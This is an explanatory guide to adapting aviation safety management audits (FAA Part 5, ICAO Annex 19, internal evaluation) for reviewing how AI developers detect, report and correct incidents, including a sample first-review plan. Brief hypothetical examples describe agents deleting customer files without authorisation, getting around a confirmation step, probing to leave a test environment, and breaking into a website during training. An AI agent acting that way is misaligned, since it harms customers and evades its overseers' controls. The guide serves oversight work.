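# Using aviation safety audits to review how AI developers handle incidents

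## What aviation safety audits check and where they came from

An aviation safety audit is a planned check of whether an airline works the way its own procedures and its regulator require. Auditors examine aircraft and crews, but also whether staff notice and report when something goes wrong, whether the report reaches a manager with the authority to act, and whether the airline then removes the cause. Airlines organise this work in a safety management system (SMS), an organisation-wide set of policies and processes for finding hazards, controlling risk and checking that the controls work.

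Someone has to review how AI developers handle incidents, whether an employee, a regulator or a hired outsider. Aviation has a well-developed method for such reviews. Most of it can be used outside aviation, but one important part depends on a recording device that AI developers lack.

### The four components of a safety management system

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States. Its guidance for airlines, *Safety Management Systems for Aviation Service Providers* (2024), describes a safety management system (SMS) as having four components. Safety policy is a written statement of the airline's objectives, who is accountable for what, what employees must report and which behaviour leads to discipline. The accountable executive, the one person who has final authority over operations and controls the money and staff, signs it. In safety risk management,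 the airline identifies hazards, estimates how likely and severe their effects would be, and designs controls to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In safety assurance, it monitors the operation to see whether the controls work. Safety promotion consists of training and communication, so that employees know the rules and how to report.

Assurance checks whether the controls designed in risk management work, and faulty controls go back to risk management for redesign. Suppose baggage vehicles keep denting an airline's parked aircraft. In risk management, managers judge the risk too high and write a control requiring drivers to stop five metres short and wait for a colleague to guide them in. Six months later, the airline's assurance work finds from repair records and employee reports that the dents continue. Under the FAA's guidance, the airline then checks whether staff used the control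 as intended. If new drivers were never trained to use it, the rule may be sound, and the airline trains them. If drivers follow the rule but still hit the aircraft because the guide cannot see the far corner of the vehicle at night, the rule is at fault, and managers return to risk management to analyse the hazard again and design another control.

Nobody can tell the two cases apart from a count of dents alone. An airline that retrains its drivers after every dent may leave a useless rule in place indefinitely. *Part 5—Safety Management Systems*, in the eCFR, the federal government's online regulations, prevents this at least on paper. It requires an airline that discovers a new hazard or an ineffective control to take it through risk management again.

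### Who sets the rules

Governments regulate airlines, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets standards for governments. Its safety management standards are in Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the 1944 treaty that underlies international air travel. ICAO's governing Council first adopted Annex 19 in February 2013. According to ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), the Council drew it largely from provisions already in the annexes on licensing, aircraft operation, airworthiness, air traffic services, accident investigation and aerodromes.

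Annex 19 requires each state to make certain organisations run a safety management system (SMS), including airlines that fly internationally, the companies that maintain those airlines' aircraft, flight schools exposed to operational risk, aircraft manufacturers, air traffic services and certified airports. Provisions that use "shall" are standards, which a state must either follow or formally tell ICAO it does not follow, while those that use "should" are recommendations. Since 1999, ICAO has also regularly audited its member states to determine whether they can oversee their own aviation industries.

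The Council adopted Amendment 2 to Annex 19 on 23 June 2025, and it applies from 26 November 2026. States must notify ICAO before 26 October 2026 of any differences that will remain between their own rules and the amended text. The most important change for auditing is a new duty on states to assess providers' safety management systems periodically and to monitor their safety performance. Previously, ICAO only recommended that states review each provider's safety performance from time to time. ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), a slide presentation for regulators in the Middle East, lists this as an upgrade from recommendation to standard. Regulators need to assess the system as well as the results because an airline can go ten years without an accident while its reporting system goes unused.

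States must now also have a policy on when a provider may resolve a safety issue internally, to the satisfaction of the authority; this too was only a recommendation before. Reviewers of an AI developer face the same question of which incidents the company may close on its own and which an outsider has to see. ICAO also withdrew the provision that each state establish an "acceptable level of safety performance", because states had found it hard to do. It now asks for indicators, with qualitative means where needed and numerical targets where appropriate. Given that difficulty, a reviewer should be slow to promise a single acceptable level for AI incidents.

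In the United States, the corresponding rule is Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR Part 5). It first applied to airlines, and the version in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Section 5.1* (2024) gave them a deadline of 9 March 2018. A revision that took effect on 28 May 2024 extended the rule to smaller operators and to manufacturers. From that date, airlines had 12 months to update their systems, and the FAA gave charter and air-tour operators 36 months to build one.

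| Who must comply | What they must do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Existing airlines (Part 121 operators) | Update their SMS to the revised rule | 28 May 2025 |
| Existing commuter and charter operators (Part 135) and air-tour operators | Put an SMS in place and send the FAA a declaration of compliance | 28 May 2027 |
| Existing manufacturers that hold both the design and the production certificate for a product, and certain holders and users of licensed designs | Submit a plan, then put the SMS in place | Plan by 28 November 2024, SMS by 28 May 2027 |
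| New applicants to operate as an airline, charter or air-tour business | Develop and implement an SMS | As part of their application |

The extension covers nearly 1,850 Part 135 operators and more than 700 air-tour providers, according to King Air Magazine's *Affected Operators Should Act Now on Expanded SMS Mandate*. AVweb's *VAI Survey Highlights Gaps In Readiness For 2027 SMS Mandate* reports on a trade association's survey of helicopter and other vertical-flight operators, in which more than a quarter of respondents were unprepared or only starting to prepare. Smaller firms often cited limited resources and uncertainty about the steps. AVweb gives no sample size, so the figure is a rough indication at best.

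Part 5 specifies what an organisation must achieve but not how. Two airlines can comply with very different systems, and the FAA wants each system to fit the operation. A business in which one pilot does everything is exempt from having a confidential employee reporting system, since the pilot has no colleague to report to. Because of this flexibility, an auditor learns little from confirming that the right document exists and has to judge whether the process works in that particular company.

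### Inspection, audit and evaluation

The FAA's *Internal Evaluation Programs* (2018) gives these words different meanings, though people outside the field use them interchangeably. The baggage vehicles are again the example.

An inspection means watching a particular event or action to see whether staff follow the correct procedure. For example, an inspector might stand beside an aircraft and watch whether a driver stops five metres short of it.

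An audit is a planned check of whether staff work the way established procedures require. For example, an auditor might review a month of arrivals at one airport, read the drivers' training records, talk to the people on the shift and compare all of it with the ground-handling manual. If the evidence shows that the airline is not meeting a stated standard, the auditor records a finding.

An evaluation is an independent review of policies, procedures and systems, and it builds on inspections and audits. If the airline runs the evaluation in-house, the evaluators must come from outside the department under review. They would ask whether the five-metre rule addresses the right hazard, whether reports of dents reach anyone who can change it, and whether last year's fix to the procedure helped. The FAA intends evaluation to catch problems before they become findings.

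The FAA also treats "systems audit" as another name for an evaluation, so a report's title doesn't reliably show what kind of review it describes, and readers have to look at what the reviewers did. One visit to one aircraft is an inspection, whatever the report's title. The FAA warns that isolated spot checks "do little more than identify symptoms of potential problems".

### Who does the checking

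The department that does the work checks it first. In the FAA's scheme, the managers who run a process must also make sure it performs safely. US airlines must have a formal system for this in aircraft maintenance, called a continuing analysis and surveillance system, which monitors their maintenance and inspection programmes and corrects deficiencies.

The airline's independent evaluators work outside the maintenance department, under an internal evaluation programme, and report directly to senior management. They assess whether systems such as maintenance are effective. The FAA says explicitly that their work does not replace the department's own monitoring. If evaluators took over the department's daily checks, nobody independent would be left to assess those checks.

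Outside organisations also check airlines. The FAA's inspectors can take enforcement action. The US Department of Defense reviews carriers that provide it with air transport and can suspend them from that work. Many airlines also undergo the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), the industry's shared audit. The FAA also recommends that an outside party review the internal evaluation programme, since even independent evaluators can lose their fresh perspective or become timid.

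The department's managers know the work best but have the most to lose from an unflattering result. Outsiders are freer to criticise, but they see what the company shows them during a limited visit. Internal evaluators have better access than outsiders and are more independent than the managers, though the same company pays their salaries. A review of an AI developer should establish early which of these positions its author holds.

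### The incident process at an AI developer

An incident process is the series of steps a company should take when, for example, its AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by using software tools) deletes customer files that nobody asked it to touch. First, the event is detected by an employee, a customer or a monitor, which is an automated system that reads the stored records of agents' runs and flags some for human review. Next, a person reports it to the staff who handle incidents. They triage the report, deciding whether it describes a real incident and how serious it is. They escalate a serious one to people with the authority to withdraw the agent or halt its training, and to inform anyone outside the company who needs to know. Investigators then reconstruct what happened and look for the cause. Finally, the company corrects the cause by changing the model, its permissions, the monitor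 or a procedure, and later checks that the correction worked.

An airline safety manager would recognise nearly all of this as safety assurance, with a final step that can lead back to risk management. As in the baggage example, the remedy depends on why the control failed. If an engineer switched off a confirmation step that should have stopped the deletion, the developer needs to enforce that control. If the step was on and the agent found a way around it, the developer needs to design a new one.

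Inspection, audit and evaluation apply just as directly to AI developers. An inspector could sit with the engineer on duty while she handles one alert. An auditor could draw fifty closed incidents from the last quarter and compare their handling with the written procedure. An evaluator could ask whether the procedure would catch an incident that no monitor flags.

Reporting is the weak point in the process. An engineer who notices odd behaviour a week before a product launch has reasons to keep quiet or decide that it was nothing, as does a pilot who has flown a bad approach. Aviation authorities have long faced this problem, and they address it partly by protecting people who report. Part 5 requires a confidential system in which employees can report "without concern of reprisal". Under Annex 19, states are to keep protected safety data out of disciplinary and court proceedings, with exceptions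 for cases such as apparent gross negligence or wilful misconduct. ICAO's reason is that people may stop supplying the data if authorities use it for other purposes.

Protection encourages reports but does not show how many are missing. To find that out, an airline needs a second source, and many have one in the flight data that their aircraft record whether or not the crew reports anything. If the recordings show forty approaches flown too fast and pilots reported ten of them, the airline knows that thirty went unreported. From the ten reports alone, it could not tell whether there had been few incidents or pilots had failed to report them. Even in aviation, this second source is not universal. The FAA notes that ICAO's standards require operators of aeroplanes over 27,000 kilograms to analyse flight data, while Part 5 leaves this voluntary for American operators.

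AI developers have no standard equivalent. They may keep very detailed logs of what their agents did, but there is no common standard for what a log must contain, how long it must be kept, or which recorded events count as incidents. The company under review usually decides all of this itself. If an agent deletes the wrong files and no monitor flags the run and no employee reports it, a reviewer who counts reports will miss the incident, whether or not the company kept the evidence in its logs.

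## Setting up the review: independence, standards and schedule

An airline's independent evaluators work under its internal evaluation programme, a system that dates from the late 1980s, according to the FAA's *Repair Station Internal Evaluation Programs* (1995). The FAA had found that top airline managers were focusing mostly on finance and neglecting operations, particularly compliance with safety rules. It considered requiring airlines to verify their own compliance continuously instead of leaving the job to government inspectors, but decided that a rule would be premature and encouraged airlines to do this voluntarily. It published the 128-page *Air Carrier Internal Evaluation Model Program Guide* (1992) to help them draw up their own audit plans.

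The FAA argued that an airline is better placed than a government inspector to find its own faults, partly because the airline has more people to check its operation. The argument is at least as strong for an AI developer, whose agents may complete thousands of runs between an outsider's visits.

The programme is still voluntary. Under its current guidance, Advisory Circular 120-59B, the FAA gives advice but neither approves nor accepts an airline's programme. But airlines that fly for the Department of Defense must have a programme that the department finds acceptable. An airline can use the programme to meet the evaluation requirement in Part 5.

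Managers who adopt a programme voluntarily can weaken it when it becomes inconvenient, so the evaluators need a written mandate before they start. The FAA wants the mandate to identify who may carry out evaluations, recommend corrections, verify that departments make them, and change the programme. At an AI developer, the mandate should also state what information the evaluators may see. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds: structural (policies and organisation charts), procedural (internal reports and control designs), operational (interviews and incident records) and technical (logs, monitoring systems and code). Evaluators who see only policies and control designs can confirm that an incident process exists but not that anyone follows it. The paper gives the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company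 that had risk registers and incident-handling policies in 2017 but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, which attackers exploited.

### Who receives the report

Evaluators report to senior management, which the FAA defines as the chief executive, the president, the chief operating officer or someone else with the authority to resolve problems. The FAA also asks for an organisation chart that shows this reporting line. If the report had to pass through the head of the audited department, that person could soften it.

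An AI developer can send the report to an executive, a board committee, or both. The chief executive can withdraw a model the same day, faster than a committee that meets every few months. But the chief executive usually also decides when to launch and answers to investors for revenue, so has a reason to treat a finding as minor. The FAA had much the same concern about airlines in the 1980s. Directors have less at stake in any one launch, but they depend on others to tell them what is going on.

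The internal audit profession favours reporting to the board. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes a unit that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, typically to its audit committee. In the FAA's sample manual for a large airline, the head of internal evaluation reports to both the chief executive and the board's safety committee. Reporting to both is better for reviewing an incident process, because the executive has to act on the report and the committee can check whether the executive did.

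AI companies have begun to commit to something similar. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in late September that six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord with the US president on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company is to designate an independent board committee to receive reports from internal teams and outside auditors and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

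Finding the right committee takes some work because these companies have unusual structures. OpenAI (2026) describes its risk management in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May. Under the framework, material updates go to both the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for compliance with European rules. A reviewer at OpenAI may need to report to both.

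Anthropic's president chairs its board, and its chief executive is also a member. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its October filing to sell shares to the public, a trust generally elects and removes the directors who will form a majority of the board, and the trustees have no financial interest in the company. A committee of directors elected by the trust, with no executives on it, would be further from management than the full board.

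Whoever receives the report also has to discuss it. The FAA recommends a senior management review at least once a year, with an agenda sent out a week ahead. Managers go through unfinished actions from the last review, significant or systemic deficiencies and their corrections, changes that could affect the programme, new objectives, and the resources needed. They record their decisions, and the evaluators later assess whether the review is working. At an AI developer, an evaluator could pick three serious findings and check the minutes for a decision that followed from each.

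### Whether the safety team may audit itself

As in aviation, evaluators should come from outside the department under review, which here is the team that runs the incident process. If that team did the audit, its members would be judging their own decisions about which events counted as incidents. A developer will be tempted to use them anyway, because they know the process best and may be the only people who can read an agent log with confidence. For companies too small to have a separate evaluation department, the FAA advised in 1995 that the people responsible for an area should at least have no part in choosing who evaluates it.

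In the sample manual in the FAA's current guidance, the director of internal evaluation reports to the chief executive through the director of safety, who approves the evaluators' budget and any changes to their programme. The director of safety also sets up the incident reporting system and investigates incidents. Evaluators who review incident reporting are therefore examining their own boss's work, a conflict that doesn't arise when they review baggage handling. The manual offers some protection, since the evaluators also report to the board's safety committee and the airline's separate internal audit department appraises the programme every two years. But an AI developer that copied this structure would still have its head of safety supervising the audit of the safety team. When the audit covers incident handling, the lead evaluator should come from outside the safety organisation.

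The remaining problem is expertise. Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff internal audit. An in-house team keeps sensitive data inside the company, but outsiders may suspect that it isn't independent. An outside firm can start quickly, but it needs access to material that a developer may not want to share. A permanent internal head of audit can also bring in outside specialists for particular reviews. Gomez and colleagues think this third option gives developers the most flexibility, though it requires more coordination.

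They also recommend a cooling-off period before auditors assess controls they helped to design. For example, a safety engineer who wrote the triage rules should not be judging them a few months later. The engineer can still explain the logs to the evaluators, as long as someone else decides what counts as a finding.

A developer can change the arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018, then shared the work with outsiders, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. Under any arrangement, a developer should also have the outside review that the FAA recommends for airlines' programmes.

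### What is known about internal audit at AI developers

Internal audit is standard at listed companies, in financial services and in the public sector, but it is new to AI developers. Schuett made the case for it in 2023, arguing that internal auditors could identify risk management practices that do not work, give the board more accurate information, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. He also warned that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a practice that doesn't work.

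In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' overall governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Outside organisations were testing particular models for dangerous capabilities, and developers held certificates for information security. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models had given developers a reason to do more. Those who sign it must decide and document who assesses whether their processes for managing systemic risk are adequate, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but they can choose how to staff the work.

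In *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader*, an undated job advertisement, OpenAI describes building an internal audit function "from the ground up". It lists the post under Finance. The person hired will lead audits of finance, operations and compliance, and support reporting to executives, regulators and the board. OpenAI does not mention AI safety incidents in the advertisement, though it includes technology and cybersecurity among the risks the wider team will assess. One advertisement is weak evidence of what a team will do, so a reviewer should ask for the audit plan and check whether it includes the incident process.

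In its governance framework, OpenAI promises "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" of whether its risk management functions follow the framework, and an assessment of the framework at least every 12 months. It does not mention internal audit there. Legal and compliance staff can do useful checks, but they may have helped write the rules and advised on individual incidents. A reviewer should find out whether they did.

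The September accord may push the other signatories in the same direction. According to Business Standard, each company is to empower an internal team to check that its controls, monitoring and detection work. The accord is voluntary. It came after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, published its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

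### Choosing the standard

An auditor can record a finding only against a stated standard. The FAA wants airlines to write a standard for each area with help from that area's managers, and to make sure the managers understand it before the evaluation begins. An airline can assemble the standard from government regulations, its own procedures and outside standards such as IOSA's. An AI developer has three main sources for its standards.

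The first is its safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out how it will keep the risks of its most capable models acceptable. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve developers with such policies in an edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Frameworks are useful as standards because they are public and senior people have committed to them. But they deal mainly with what a model can do and when the company may release it, and often contain little about handling incidents. They also change, so the evaluator has to use the version in force on the day of each incident. METR's count included version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and by summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute was commenting on version 3.0.

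The developer's written incident procedure is much more specific. If it gives an engineer four hours to assign a severity level, an auditor can take fifty cases and count how many met the deadline. But the team under review probably wrote the procedure, and a team can easily comply with a lax one. A first review of an AI developer should therefore assess both the procedure and compliance with it.

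Legal duties are the hardest standard for the company to weaken, but they may cover only a small share of what goes wrong. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet Californian and European requirements, and it covers risks of severe harm, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An agent deleting a customer's files is far less severe. OpenAI has a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan with a broader scope, and a plan of that kind is the natural main standard for the review. The evaluator can add the legal duties for the cases they cover and use the safety framework to check who has the authority to stop a model.

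All of these documents contain wording that is hard to audit. OpenAI writes in its framework that after an incident it "may also conduct a retrospective if needed". If nobody held a retrospective, an auditor would have no finding to record, because the company never promised to hold one. Before the review starts, the evaluator should turn such phrases into requirements that a case can fail to meet, for example "the team writes a retrospective within 30 days of every incident in the top two severity levels". The safety team should comment on the draft, but the evaluator should have the last word so that the team does not set the standards for its own review. If the managers will not agree to any testable version, the evaluator should report that.

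### Setting the schedule

The FAA's guidance describes three types of evaluation. Planned evaluations follow a published calendar. Special evaluations respond to a worrying trend, a concern raised by the FAA or a priority of senior management. In follow-up evaluations, evaluators check whether a department made a promised correction and whether it worked. The FAA advises leaving room in the calendar for special and follow-up evaluations.

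A planned cycle may last up to three years, but the FAA has recommended much shorter intervals in some cases. Its 1995 guidance for repair stations called for a review of every key area at least once a year, and under the current sample manual each major department is evaluated every quarter.

Three years between evaluations would be far too long for an AI developer. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at about 110 days, so a company could release roughly ten major models between evaluations. They also cite an estimate that the computing power used in training doubles about every six months, which is a 64-fold increase over three years. Staffing changes too. Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and after growth like that, many of the people handling incidents would never have met the last evaluator. A review of how a developer handled incidents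 with a chatbot is also weak evidence of how it will handle incidents with an agent that can delete files.

More frequent audits take engineers away from their work more often for interviews and document requests, and Schuett has warned of "assurance fatigue". Gomez and colleagues note that, even in high-risk industries, companies rarely audit the same area several times a year. They suggest annual reviews for governance and stable systems, and quarterly or half-yearly ones for the areas that change fastest or have just had a serious incident.

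The sample airline manual limits the burden of audits by giving each quarterly evaluation a narrow focus, such as records in the first quarter and manuals in the second. An AI developer could review detection and reporting in one quarter, triage in the next, escalation in the third and corrective action in the fourth. This would cover the whole incident process every year without four full audits. Detection deserves an extra review whenever the company releases a major model or gives its agents a new tool, since a monitor tuned on one model may miss what the next one does.

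The reporting deadline also has to be shorter. The sample manual allows up to 90 days after an audit for the formal report to senior management. With releases 110 days apart, a developer's executives might receive the report just as the company replaces the model it covers.

### Findings, concerns and corrective action plans

An evaluator records a finding when work does not meet the standard, and a concern when it meets the standard now but may not later. Both need evidence. Suppose a developer's procedure requires an engineer to alert an executive within 24 hours of any incident in which an agent destroys customer data. If the evaluator examines 20 such incidents and nobody alerted the executive in time in six of them, that is a finding. If all 20 alerts were on time but the same engineer sent every one and has no deputy, that is a concern, because the company will stop complying when she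 goes on holiday.

The distinction prevents evaluators from presenting a personal opinion as a breach of the rules, but still lets them record a problem that breaks no rule yet. Recording such problems matters more at AI developers, where many procedures are new and the rules have gaps.

After a finding, the audited department writes a corrective action plan. The FAA wants five things in it, shown here for the late alerts:

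1. A description of the finding, how the evaluators discovered it and how far it extends. Six of 20 alerts were late, and all six incidents happened at a weekend.
2. The root cause, which the FAA looks for in the system and not in a person. The weekend rota lists engineers but no executive, so the engineers waited until Monday.
3. The corrective actions, including how, when and where the department will take them. The company will add an executive to the weekend rota and have the incident software page that person automatically.
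4. A schedule. The new rota starts in one week and the paging in four.
5. The names of the people responsible for each step.

The department is responsible for this corrective action plan because it has the knowledge and authority to change its own work. If the evaluators designed the plan, they would later have to judge whether their own idea had worked. The FAA lets them help with the plan and asks them to review it before the department carries it out, but the department remains accountable for it. The evaluators then track progress, report on it independently to senior management, and may return unannounced. Under the sample manual, an audit stays open until the department has completed every corrective action.

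This matters for companies that signed the September accord, because the internal team that checks their controls is also expected to make sure the problems it finds are fixed. The team can do that by refusing to close a finding until it has seen proof of the correction. If the team makes the corrections itself, the company will need someone else to check them.

Follow-up is harder with AI than with baggage vehicles. A five-metre stopping rule that works in June will probably still work in December, but a filter that stops today's agent from deleting files may fail with the next model. The evaluators should therefore test the correction when the department completes it and again after the next release.

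Managers may also resist written findings for fear that a regulator will use them. The FAA has reduced that fear for airlines. If an airline discovers a possible violation, reports it and meets certain other conditions, the agency closes the case with corrective or administrative action, such as a letter. If the FAA discovers an undisclosed violation, the airline may face enforcement. Before the review, an AI developer should ask its lawyers whether any of its regulators offers similar terms.

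### A plan for a first review

The plan below is for an imaginary developer that sells a coding agent to businesses. The developer has had incidents in which the agent changed or deleted files without permission, and nobody has audited its incident process.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | When the agent does something the customer did not authorise, does the company detect, report, escalate and correct it as its procedure requires? |
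| Scope | All incidents and dismissed alerts involving the coding agent from April to June, including its use by the company's own engineers. Pre-release capability tests are out of scope. |
| Standard | The incident procedure in force on the day of each incident; the parts of the safety framework on who can stop a model; legal duties to report incidents. The evaluator reduces these to about 15 testable statements before starting. |
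| Evidence requested | The full incident list; the files on every incident of the highest severity and on 50 others chosen at random; 50 alerts that staff dismissed, with their agent logs; customer complaints about lost or altered files; on-call rotas; changes to the monitor's settings; last year's corrective actions; minutes of executive decisions on incidents. |
| People interviewed | Two on-call engineers, one of whom works nights; the head of incident response; the agent's product manager; a customer support worker; an employee who has reported an incident; the lawyer who decides on outside reporting; the executive who can withdraw the agent. |
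| Team | A lead evaluator from outside the safety organisation, an outside incident-response specialist, and a safety engineer who explains the logs but does not decide findings. |
| Timing and recipients | Six weeks from start to report. The report goes to the chief executive and the board committee on the same day. Follow-up after 90 days and after the next model release. |
| Triggers for a special evaluation | A customer or journalist discovers a serious incident before the company does; someone releases a model or tool without the required safety approval; logging or the monitor fails for more than a day; a model proves unexpectedly capable or crosses a threshold in the safety framework; the number of reports halves or doubles within a month; another developer discloses a similar incident. |

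The evaluator should draw the sample, since the department would choose tidy files. Fifty random files are enough to reveal a common problem but may miss a rare one. If staff mishandled one incident in ten, the chance that the sample includes none of those cases is about 0.5 percent. If they mishandled one in fifty, it is about 36 percent. The evaluator therefore reads every file at the highest severity, where even a rare failure matters.

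The reviewers examine dismissed alerts and customer complaints because the incident list contains only what somebody chose to call an incident. They also interview a support worker, because customers who lose files usually call support and the safety team may never hear about it.

The triggers should start a special evaluation automatically. The FAA bases its special evaluations largely on senior management's concerns and priorities, but an executive at an AI developer may delay one if a launch is a week away. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a focused review of this kind takes six to eight weeks. That is about half the time between major releases, so a developer that spends a month deciding whether to begin may not have the results before its next model is released.

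## Testing the incident process requirement by requirement

The plan for a first review calls for about 15 testable statements. Part 5, the American rule on safety management, is a good source because its provisions on safety assurance are short and cover the process from noticing a problem to fixing it. Section 5.71(a) lists eight kinds of data that an airline must collect. Other provisions require the airline to analyse the data, have its accountable executive review the results, correct what is wrong, warn outsiders and keep records. A reviewer who copied some of these provisions word for word would miss serious AI incidents, so those provisions need rewriting first.

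### The eight sources of data

Airline managers monitor daily operations by supervising staff, checking that pilots' qualifications are current and reading records kept for other purposes. The FAA mentions duty logs, work cards, oil consumption, cancellations and customer feedback forms. Besides its monitors, an AI developer has similar records, such as cloud bills, refused network connections and support tickets. If refused connections from one test environment jump from ten a day to a thousand, an agent may be trying to get out of that environment. A reviewer should ask which systems the monitors cover, since a company may watch its customers' agents closely but barely watch its own training runs.

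Airlines must also watch for changes in the world around them. In winter, for example, an airline may need different schedules and routes. For a developer, such changes include customers using an agent for work nobody planned for, attackers publishing a new way to deceive it, and updates to outside software the agent relies on.

An audit under § 5.71(a) can be simple. According to the FAA, a small airline is already doing one when it compares its list of postponed repairs with its receipts for parts. A developer could compare its closed incidents with the changes that engineers actually made to code or permissions. Auditors may come from the department under review as long as they do not audit their own work. The FAA also expects audits of contractors where necessary. A developer's contractors could include outside firms that test models.

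Part 5 requires evaluations of the safety management system, which show the accountable executive how well it is working at a given time. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a report on the incident process by someone who does not run it. A reviewer who asks for "recent evaluations" may receive benchmark scores instead, because an evaluation at an AI company is usually a test of what a model can do.

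An airline has to define which types of incidents and accidents it will investigate. The FAA wants investigators to focus on what went wrong rather than who did it, and to use outside data, such as government accident investigations, where they can. But the FAA reads Part 5 as covering only incidents that directly affect the aviation product or service. An AI developer should not copy that limit. Under it, nobody would have to investigate a model that broke into someone's website during training, because the company had not yet released the model and so no product was affected.

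Airlines must also investigate reports that someone may have broken a regulation or one of the airline's own controls, even if no harm followed. At an AI developer, an engineer might run a test agent without the required approval or turn off logging to save disk space. Investigators need to distinguish mistakes from deliberate breaches and find out why each happened. If a developer with hundreds of engineers has done no such investigation in a year, it has probably stopped looking for breaches.

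Confidential employee reports are another required source. The reporting system must accept hazards, concerns and suggested improvements as well as incidents, and be open to everyone whose work directly affects safety. At an AI developer, that includes contractors and customer support workers as well as researchers.

When another organisation warns an airline of a hazard, the airline must investigate the warning as it would an employee's report. AI developers receive such warnings from security researchers, customers and competitors. With an executive's permission, an evaluator can send a harmless test warning to the company's public contact address and time the reply.

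| Source in § 5.71(a) | Evidence to ask a developer for | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Monitoring of operations | A list of every environment where agents run and the monitor that covers it; a month of alerts and refused connections | Internal training or test runs have no monitor |
| (2) Monitoring of the environment | A dated list of outside changes in the past six months, with the team's response to each | The team learned of a new kind of attack from a customer |
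| (3) Audits | Audit reports and the samples behind them | Staff closed incidents as fixed, but nobody changed the code or permissions |
| (4) Evaluations | The latest independent report on the incident process, with its author's job title | The company has only the results of model tests |
| (5) Investigation of incidents | The written definition of an incident; ten closed files | The definition leaves out unreleased models, or the files name a culprit but no cause |
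| (6) Investigation of non-compliance | A log of exceptions, disabled controls and missed approvals | Exceptions have no end date |
| (7) Confidential employee reporting | The number of reports from each department, and the replies | Whole departments file nothing, or reporters never hear back |
| (8) Hazards notified from outside | The public inbox, with times of receipt, first reading and decision | Warnings wait unread, or staff close them without looking at the logs |

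### Why the FAA prefers confidential to anonymous reports

In a confidential system, a trusted person knows who filed each report but hides the name from the manager who has to fix the problem. If investigators need more information, the trusted person asks the reporter for it. The FAA does not prohibit anonymous reporting, but it considers the inability to follow up with the reporter a serious disadvantage.

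The disadvantage is greater at an AI developer. Suppose an engineer writes that last week a test agent got into a website it should not have entered. If the company ran forty million agent tasks that week, investigators may never find the one the engineer meant. A trusted person could ask the engineer for the run number.

Hiding the name may not be enough. If only two engineers worked on that run, their manager can guess who reported it. The FAA wants organisations to remove identifying details "without losing essential information", but here the run number is both identifying and essential, so the engineer also needs protection against reprisal. A reviewer can check this by asking the trusted person, in confidence, what has happened to the careers of people who reported incidents last year.

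Anonymous reports are still useful because an employee whose concern is about the trusted person or the chief executive may not report it any other way. Some reporting software gives an anonymous reporter a case number and a mailbox, so investigators can ask questions without learning the reporter's name. A developer would do well to offer this as a second channel.

An outside reporting channel does not replace the company's own. American aviation workers can also report to a national system run by NASA, but the airline does not learn of these reports and so cannot investigate them.

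### From data to decisions

Section 5.71(b) requires an airline to analyse the data it collects. The FAA warns that organisations commonly treat each report, audit finding or investigation in isolation and so miss problems in the system. Suppose the support staff for a developer's AI agent receive five complaints about missing files, a monitor logs a rise in delete commands, and an engineer reports that a confirmation step sometimes fails to appear. Three teams could each close their own item as minor, even though together the items suggest that the agent has been deleting files without asking.

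The analysis can be simple, and having experts read the employee reports may be the best method. An evaluator can test the analysis by taking one serious incident, searching all eight sources for earlier traces of it, and finding out whether anyone had connected them.

Under § 5.73, the company then assesses its safety performance, and the accountable executive must review the assessment. It covers whether staff comply with the controls, whether the controls work, how well the safety management system performs, and whether new hazards or changes in the operating environment have appeared. Part 5 sets no interval for these assessments, so the company has to set its own.

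A reviewer should look for decisions in the minutes and interview the executive without the safety team in the room. An executive who cannot name one control that failed in the past year has probably seen only a summary of closed tickets. A developer also fails this requirement if the person it calls accountable cannot delay a launch or reallocate funds.

The FAA illustrates the sequence with an imaginary airline, Flyslow Aviation. An employee reports that the tool room has issued an uncalibrated tool. The tool room's manager realises that this may break a regulation, and the airline discloses it to the FAA. Investigators read past audits and interview staff, and they find that the tool room has switched from manual to computer tracking since the last audit. The airline treats the problem as a new hazard and takes it through risk management. Staff check all the data in the tracking software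 and start reviewing expiry dates at the beginning of every shift. Managers also put up signs and remind people at meetings. After a period with no more uncalibrated tools, the airline closes the case.

The signs and reminders are the weakest part, since they depend on busy people remembering them. The check at every shift is stronger, and it also lets the airline see whether the problem has stopped. Without it, a period with no reports could mean that nobody was reporting. A developer that closes an incident because "it has not happened again" should have to explain how it would have detected a recurrence.

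### Correcting the practice or redesigning the control

As with the baggage vehicles, a company corrects the practice if staff did not follow a control, and redesigns the control if they followed it and the results were still bad. Section 5.75 covers correcting the practice, and the FAA also applies that section when staff lacked the resources they needed.

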